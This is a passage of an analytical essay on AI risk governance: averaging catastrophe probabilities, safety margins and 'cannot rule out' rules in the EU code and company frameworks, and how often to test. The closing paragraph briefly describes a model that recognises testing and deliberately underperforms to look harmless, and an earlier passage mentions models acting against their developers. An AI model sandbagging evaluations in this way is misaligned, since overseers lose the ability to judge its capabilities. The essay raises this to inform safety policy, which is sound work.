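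Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each of six steps to catastrophe, assuming that artificial general intelligence is built and that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the six average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. He then ran 5,000 simulations, each using one randomly chosen respondent's answer for every step. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about one in 20. The *geometric mean*, which averages the results on a logarithmic scale, was about 1.6%. Bates presented this as the best estimate, though he put more emphasis on the finding that we probably live in a low-risk world.

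The results are lopsided because one low probability makes the product small, however high the others are. For example, suppose catastrophe requires two independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The risk is 9% or less in three of the four cases, and the geometric mean is 9%.

The average risk is still 25%, the same as if each step had a known probability of 50%, because the average of the product equals the product of the averages when uncertainties about the steps are independent. Spread alone therefore hasn't made catastrophe less likely. Bates puts the simple average at perhaps 15%, so most of the fall to 1.6% comes from switching to a geometric mean.

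A single decision should be based on the average probability, by the same reasoning as Kaplan and Garrick's coin. Suppose a government can pay 20 to prevent a loss of 1,000. If it uses a probability of 1.6%, it will calculate an expected loss of 16 and decline. But if the average probability is 15%, the expected loss is 150, and the government should pay.

Bates took his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no sign of alien civilisations. He quotes Scott Alexander's illustration of their idea, in which God tosses a coin and creates either 10 billion civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance of an empty sky, which can't be worked out from the average alone. In Bates's model the uncertain quantity is already the probability of catastrophe, so its average is the overall probability of catastrophe.

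His method also assumes that a respondent's answers to different steps are unrelated, and he concedes that it is very sensitive to this assumption. In the example with two steps, suppose both probabilities are 10% in an easy world and 90% in a hard one. The risk is then either 1% or 81%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. The cyber risk model partly avoids this problem by taking all its factors from one expert at a time. Bates's respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, and their average was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the steps. Positive correlation between the answers could explain this gap, though there could be other reasons.

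Bates's argument is stronger when there is time to learn more before deciding. Suppose a safeguard against the loss of 1,000 costs 300. At an average risk of 25%, the government should decline it and accept an expected loss of 250. If the government could first find out which of the four original cases was true, it would buy the safeguard only when the risk was 81%, and its average loss would fall to about 123. This supports Bates's recommendation to research whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world and to plan separately for each. He also accepts that a 1.6% chance of catastrophe would justify a great deal of preventive work, because the decision ultimately depends on the expected value of prevention.

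### Counting the same spread twice

Once a model has averaged harm over the full range of possibilities, its result already includes the effect of spread on expected harm. In the earlier example, where harm rises with the square of task length, the wide forecast implies $164 billion of expected harm, $64 billion more than the harm at the average capability. If an assessor then adds 64% "for uncertainty", the total becomes $269 billion. A government that relied on this figure would accept a certain loss of $250 billion to avoid a gamble that loses $164 billion on average. It might have a reason to do so, but that reason can't be the curve of the harm function, because the $164 billion already includes its effect.

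Double counting is harder to notice when it happens inside the model. A cautious assessor might use a 90th percentile estimate for each of the four factors in the cyber risk model and believe that harm has a 10% chance of exceeding their product. If the factors are independent, equally uncertain and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the chance is only about 0.5%. If a regulator then adds its own margin for error, nobody will know how much caution the final figure contains.

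A further adjustment is reasonable if it covers something the model left out. The cyber risk model holds capability fixed, so adding an allowance for the spread of capability forecasts would not count that uncertainty twice. The model also excludes entirely new kinds of attack. Kaplan and Garrick's approach would be to add an "other" category for scenarios nobody has thought of, and to estimate its frequency partly from the fact that none has happened yet. That is weak evidence about AI risk, because future systems may have abilities that no past system had. Still, a separate category is easier to scrutinise than a general increase in the risk estimate.

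Other reasons could also justify an adjustment. A model that measures harm in dollars may leave out risk aversion, and a government may be averse to ambiguity even when expected harm is the same. A regulator might also want to encourage research. If approval depends only on the mean, a developer who expects a better safety study to leave the mean unchanged has little to gain from paying for it. A penalty for wide uncertainty would give the developer a reason to narrow it. Each reason implies a different size of adjustment, so the assessor should say which one applies.

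An assessor can check how much uncertainty about an input already adds to a model's estimate of expected harm by running the model twice, once with the input's full distribution and once with the input fixed at its average. For the wide capability forecast, the difference is the $64 billion. If the two runs give the same result, either harm is proportional to the input or the model never used the input's distribution. The assessor needs to add the distribution only in the second case.

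## Scenarios, safety margins and precautionary rules in AI risk governance

Developers and governments seldom calculate expected harm before they decide how to treat a new AI system. Some instead describe several scenarios and plan for all of them. Others require a safety margin between a system's estimated capability and the level they consider dangerous, or assume the system has reached that level unless tests rule it out. These methods all make decisions depend on the spread of possible capabilities, though their users rarely state how much.

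### Scenarios without probabilities

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) present four scenarios for 2030, which they developed with the OECD.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with detailed instructions and checking | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
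| Progress slows | Longer tasks on a computer, as a useful assistant that can't reliably learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks that might take a person a month, with high-level direction | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work as well as people or better, in pursuit of broad strategic goals | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

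Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible and give none of them a probability. The range is wide partly because small differences in the rate of progress compound. Bengio and colleagues report that better algorithms may cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year, but that the evidence is consistent with any factor from two to six. Over four years, an annual factor of two compounds to 16, a factor of three to 81, and a factor of six to about 1,300.

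A set of scenarios without probabilities has no average or variance, so nobody can use it to calculate expected harm or check whether uncertainty has grown since the last edition. It can still show which policies would fail in one of the scenarios. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They conclude that policymakers need contingency plans for several scenarios.

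*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which RAND researchers produced with language models doing most of the drafting, makes a similar recommendation. It compares AI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. On this view, a good strategy is flexible enough to pursue different objectives as circumstances change, adaptive enough to respond to developments nobody anticipated, and robust enough to withstand shocks.

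Flexibility usually costs something, and whether it is worth the cost depends on how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose a government can prepare for transformative AI with a plan designed for 2035, which loses $2 billion for each year between 2035 and the actual arrival, or with a flexible plan that loses $5 billion whatever the date. If AI is equally likely to arrive in 2034 or 2036, the specialised plan loses $2 billion and is better. If AI is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2042, the average date is still 2035, but the specialised plan loses $14 billion and the flexible plan is better.

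The RAND report also observes that the gap between optimistic and pessimistic forecasts has narrowed. If so, flexibility has become somewhat less valuable, although forecasters may have converged only because they make the same errors.

For security, the report recommends assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability is far worse than building the means to test for it too early. It suggests reassessing plans if, for example, AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. But it cautions against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute their significance when AI crosses them.

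### Margins and forecasts in the EU code

European regulators and the leading AI companies have nevertheless built their rules around thresholds. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers set tiers for each major risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead.

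That decision has to include a safety margin, which must "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The examples include capability improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and users who get round the safeguards.

The code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't specify its size. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose. However, developers have to describe their margins to the AI Office, the EU body that receives their safety reports, so officials can compare them. An example framework that METR (2025) prepared for companies following the code also leaves the size open, but it links the margin directly to uncertainty: "Safety margins are applied based on uncertainty levels."

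The code also requires a developer to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. These estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and the developer must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind them.

The code has no formula connecting the width of this forecast to the size of the margin, but it links them indirectly by requiring a developer to act in advance if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that a risk will soon become unacceptable. Suppose two developers both expect to reach the next tier in three years, one with a range of two to four years and the other with a range of six months to eight years. The second has more reason to act now. Whether it must depends on how probable an outcome has to be to count as foreseeable, and the code gives no figure.

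The introduction to the code also puts some of the burden of proof on developers. In many cases, they should use state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with simpler ones. The introduction invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess, and says developers should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks. Extrapolation mainly helps with the central forecast, so a developer that extrapolated a single trend line would still know little about the spread of possible outcomes.

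Company frameworks have used a different kind of margin. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a "safety buffer", a gap between the warning signs that tests look for and the dangerous capability itself. According to the paper, the first versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework discussed this gap explicitly, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy relied on it implicitly.

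All three companies have since revised these documents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists versions from April, May and September 2025. Anthropic replaced its version again in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the new policy dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A safety margin gives less protection if a developer can continue development after using it up.

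### How large a margin?

Suppose tests put a model's capability at 80 on some scale, and the dangerous level begins at 100. A simple margin is a multiple of the *standard error*, the typical size of the error in the estimate. The developer adds safeguards if

m + ks ≥ T

where m is the estimated capability, s is the standard error, T is the threshold and k sets the degree of caution. With k at 2 and a standard error of 5, the left-hand side is 90 and the model needs no extra safeguards. With a standard error of 12, it is 104 and the model does. The best estimate is 80 in both cases, so only the spread has changed the requirement.

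A "cannot rule out" rule works the same way once someone decides how small a chance counts as ruled out. If that chance is α, the developer adds safeguards whenever the probability that capability exceeds the threshold is greater than α. When errors are normally distributed, this is a margin of k standard errors, where k depends on α as follows.

| Largest chance that counts as ruled out (α) | Equivalent k | Standard error above which the model needs safeguards |
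|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 15.6 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 12.2 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 8.6 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 6.5 |

If the standard error is 10, the model needs safeguards under the 1% rule but not under the 5% rule. Two companies could therefore both promise to act on any danger they can't rule out and still respond differently to the same test results. If α were zero, every model would need safeguards, because a normal curve assigns some probability to every level of capability.

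One way to choose α is to compare expected harm with the cost of safeguards. If safeguards cost $2 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm, they are worth buying whenever the chance of danger is above 2%, which corresponds to a k of about 2.05. The weak claim is enough to justify this margin, because spread matters here through its effect on the chance of crossing a threshold. A developer that insisted on 0.1% with the same costs would sometimes spend $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of little more than $100 million, and would need a further reason to do so, such as aversion to ambiguity. If a regulator then added its own margin for the same uncertainty, that uncertainty would be counted twice.

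Part of what the EU code calls a safety margin allows for tests that underestimate a model's capability, which is a separate problem from the spread around expected capability. Barnett and Thiergart note that a successful test proves a model can do something, while a failed one may only mean that the testers didn't find the right method. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking ability, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them after several.

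Suppose the original 5% had come from 100 trials. The standard error would be about 2 percentage points, so a margin of two standard errors would allow for a true figure of just over 9%. More trials would shrink the margin without bringing the estimate any closer to 71%. Because weak testing makes capability look too low, the developer should first raise the estimate by the expected shortfall, d, and then add a margin for the error that remains:

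m + d + ks ≥ T

Here d corrects the average, and only ks depends on the spread. Reporting the two separately would make a developer's reasoning much easier to check.

### Acting on a danger that tests can't rule out

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added the safeguards without having shown that the models were dangerous in this way.

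OpenAI has since done the same for hacking. Its Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and, above it, "Critical". OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that a more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, and it limited access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

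The stricter controls were therefore in place more than three weeks before the designation. The precaution looks justified in this case, because if OpenAI had waited until it was sure, staff could have kept using a model at its highest danger level under weaker controls.

A single success is weak evidence of how often such a rule raises false alarms. A company that treats a model as dangerous when the chance of danger is 2% should expect to be wrong 49 times out of 50, while one that waits for a chance of at least 50% should be wrong no more than half the time. Both companies could say they "cannot rule out" danger. To tell the two policies apart, outsiders would need a list of every model that a company treated as dangerous on this basis, and what later tests found.

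The Astra case also doesn't isolate the effect of spread. Astra was more capable than earlier models, so OpenAI's best estimate of its hacking ability had presumably risen as well. A better example would be a model that got the same test scores as its predecessor but was tested less reliably.

### How often to test

Safety margins in the EU code and in company frameworks mostly apply to existing models. Capability forecasts matter more for deciding when to test again, because a developer needs to detect warning signs early enough to respond.

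Barnett and Thiergart show that this requires assuming that measurable warning signs exist and that testers will see them before the dangerous capability appears. The first way to fail is to test too seldom. If a warning sign appears just after one test, the developer won't see it until the next, and by then the model may already be dangerous.

The longest safe interval between tests follows from this worst case. Let G be the gap between the warning sign and the danger, measured in doublings of task length, let r be the number of doublings per year, and let L be the time in years that the developer needs to prepare safeguards. The interval I must satisfy

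I ≤ G / r − L

Suppose the warning sign is the ability to complete 4-hour tasks, danger begins at 32-hour tasks, and safeguards take six months to prepare. The gap between the warning sign and danger is then three doublings. In each row of the table, the average forecast is two doublings a year.

| Forecast of doublings per year | Time from warning to danger at the fastest rate | Longest safe interval between tests |
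|---|---|---|
| 2 for certain | 18 months | 12 months |
| 1 or 3 (equal odds) | 12 months | 6 months |
| 0 or 4 (equal odds) | 9 months | 3 months |

A developer doesn't know in advance how fast AI capabilities will improve, so it has to test often enough for the fastest plausible rate, even though progress may turn out to be slow.

That rate could be very high. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. If two doublings a year became six, the gap in the example would close in six months, only just enough time to prepare safeguards. No testing schedule would help, so the developer would have to prepare the safeguards before it saw any warning sign.

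Someone still has to decide which rates count as plausible, and can again use the costs to do so. If more frequent testing costs $100 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss when progress is fast, it is worth paying for if the chance of fast progress is above 1%. Both groups' estimates are above that threshold, so the developer should pay for the testing.

Fixed intervals in current rules may be too long for this. The code calls for developers to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months. It also requires an updated report on each developer's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). Six months would be just short enough in the second row of the table and too long in the third. RAND's report warns that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late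 2020s, and recommends tracking several indicators in real time.

The code partly solves the problem by also requiring lighter tests at "trigger points", which a developer can define by time, computing power or stage of development. A trigger based on progress makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up, but computing power is an unreliable measure of progress. Suppose a developer tests whenever its training computing power has quadrupled. At the recent growth rate of five times a year, it would test about every ten months. If algorithms also become two to six times as efficient each year, effective computing power would grow by a factor of between 7 and 19 between tests.

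More frequent tests don't help with Barnett and Thiergart's other kind of failure, in which the warning sign and the dangerous capability appear together. One breakthrough might cause both, or a better way of using an existing model might reveal both. In a harmless example from Bengio and colleagues, models abruptly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

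If the danger is misuse, a developer can still test the finished model thoroughly and decide not to release it, provided that nobody steals it first. But Barnett and Thiergart warn that if the danger is the model itself acting against its developer's wishes, training it or using it inside the company could already be catastrophic. A wide forecast range is then a reason to put strong security and control in place before training begins.

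### Does unpredictability amplify every AI risk?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that unpredictability amplifies every other AI risk, but much of its evidence concerns forecasts that were too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores a year ahead. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected the best model to score 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50.3%. A forecast with a higher average and the same narrow range would have captured this result just as well as one with a wider range.

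The next year's results weaken the claim that progress always surprises experts. On MATH, the best model scored 69.6%, the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so he had thought a higher score more likely than not. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the result was at his 66th percentile. Neither result would surprise a forecaster with sensible ranges. According to RAND's report, Steinhardt's forecasts and those from Metaculus were the best calibrated, while a group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Some of the unpredictability was therefore due to the weaknesses of particular forecasters.

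Sudden jumps in capability are better evidence that the range of possible outcomes is wide. On ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, scores rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, and then OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% that December. A forecaster who had corrected for past underestimates by adding a few points a year would still have missed the jump.

A wider spread in AI capability forecasts lowers some risks, because it makes AI less likely to cross a danger threshold that lies below the central forecast. It raises risk most where harm can come suddenly and safeguards take a long time to prepare, as with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

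The claim is weakest for gradual harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes "enfeeblement", in which people lose skills and judgement because they hand over more and more decisions to AI. This happens through many small choices that each seem sensible when the AI looks dependable. If people were less sure what AI would be able to do in a few years, some would probably keep their own skills as insurance. This uncertainty could slow this kind of harm, although competing companies might hand over decisions anyway for fear of falling behind.

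### False alarms, bad measurement and paralysis

A rule that requires safeguards at a small chance of danger will usually require them for models that turn out to be safe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists possible drawbacks of this kind of caution. Large companies can afford to comply more easily than start-ups, restrictions can block defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the innovations that researchers never attempted. It also warns that people can justify almost any amount of spending by appealing to catastrophic possibilities.

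Safeguards that are unnecessary 98% of the time can still be worthwhile if they prevent enough harm in the other 2%, so frequent false alarms don't by themselves make a rule bad. But justifying a rule this way requires estimating the safeguards' downsides, including the less visible ones. A developer can also reduce the harm from a false alarm by choosing measures that it can relax later, such as limiting access to vetted users.

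Another worry is that rules based on uncertainty give developers a reason to distort their measurements. How they would distort them depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator acts only on proven danger, a developer gains by testing badly, since weak tests find little. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, weak tests lead to stricter requirements, so the developer has a reason to test well, but also to overstate its certainty. In the earlier example, a company with an estimate of 80 and a true standard error of 12 could avoid the safeguards by reporting a standard error of 5.

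A regulator can make it harder for developers to understate their error by setting the standard error itself. Under the code, the margin should reflect the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If past assessments have typically missed by 12 points, a developer that claims an error of 5 could have to use 12 until its record supports the lower figure. Under the code, developers should also give independent evaluators access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, which makes shallow testing easier to detect. Both remedies need a history of assessments with known outcomes, and that history is still short.

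Precaution can also replace measurement. A developer that has already decided to treat a model as dangerous avoids the expense of testing whether it is. The public may be just as safe, but nobody learns how accurate the tests were, and the next decision rests on the same poor evidence. Skipping the tests is more tempting when their range is limited. METR, for example, considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours, so they can't rule out much for a stronger model. A regulator could require the developer to keep testing after a precautionary designation.

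The most sweeping objection to a "cannot rule out" rule is that it would block every model. If tests never establish the most that a model can do, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, then no developer can prove that a model is safe, and a rule applied literally would let none through. In practice, companies have responded more often by adding safeguards and restricting access than by abandoning a model, and any α above zero lets some models through.

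Comparison with older models can also rule out many risks. The European Commission's code relaxes several duties for models that are at least as safe as a suitable reference model. If many people have used a similar model for a year without serious harm, their experience provides evidence about the new model that no laboratory test could. This evidence is much weaker if the new model can recognise when people are testing it. Barnett and Thiergart warn that such a model might deliberately perform badly. It would then resemble its harmless predecessors in every comparison.
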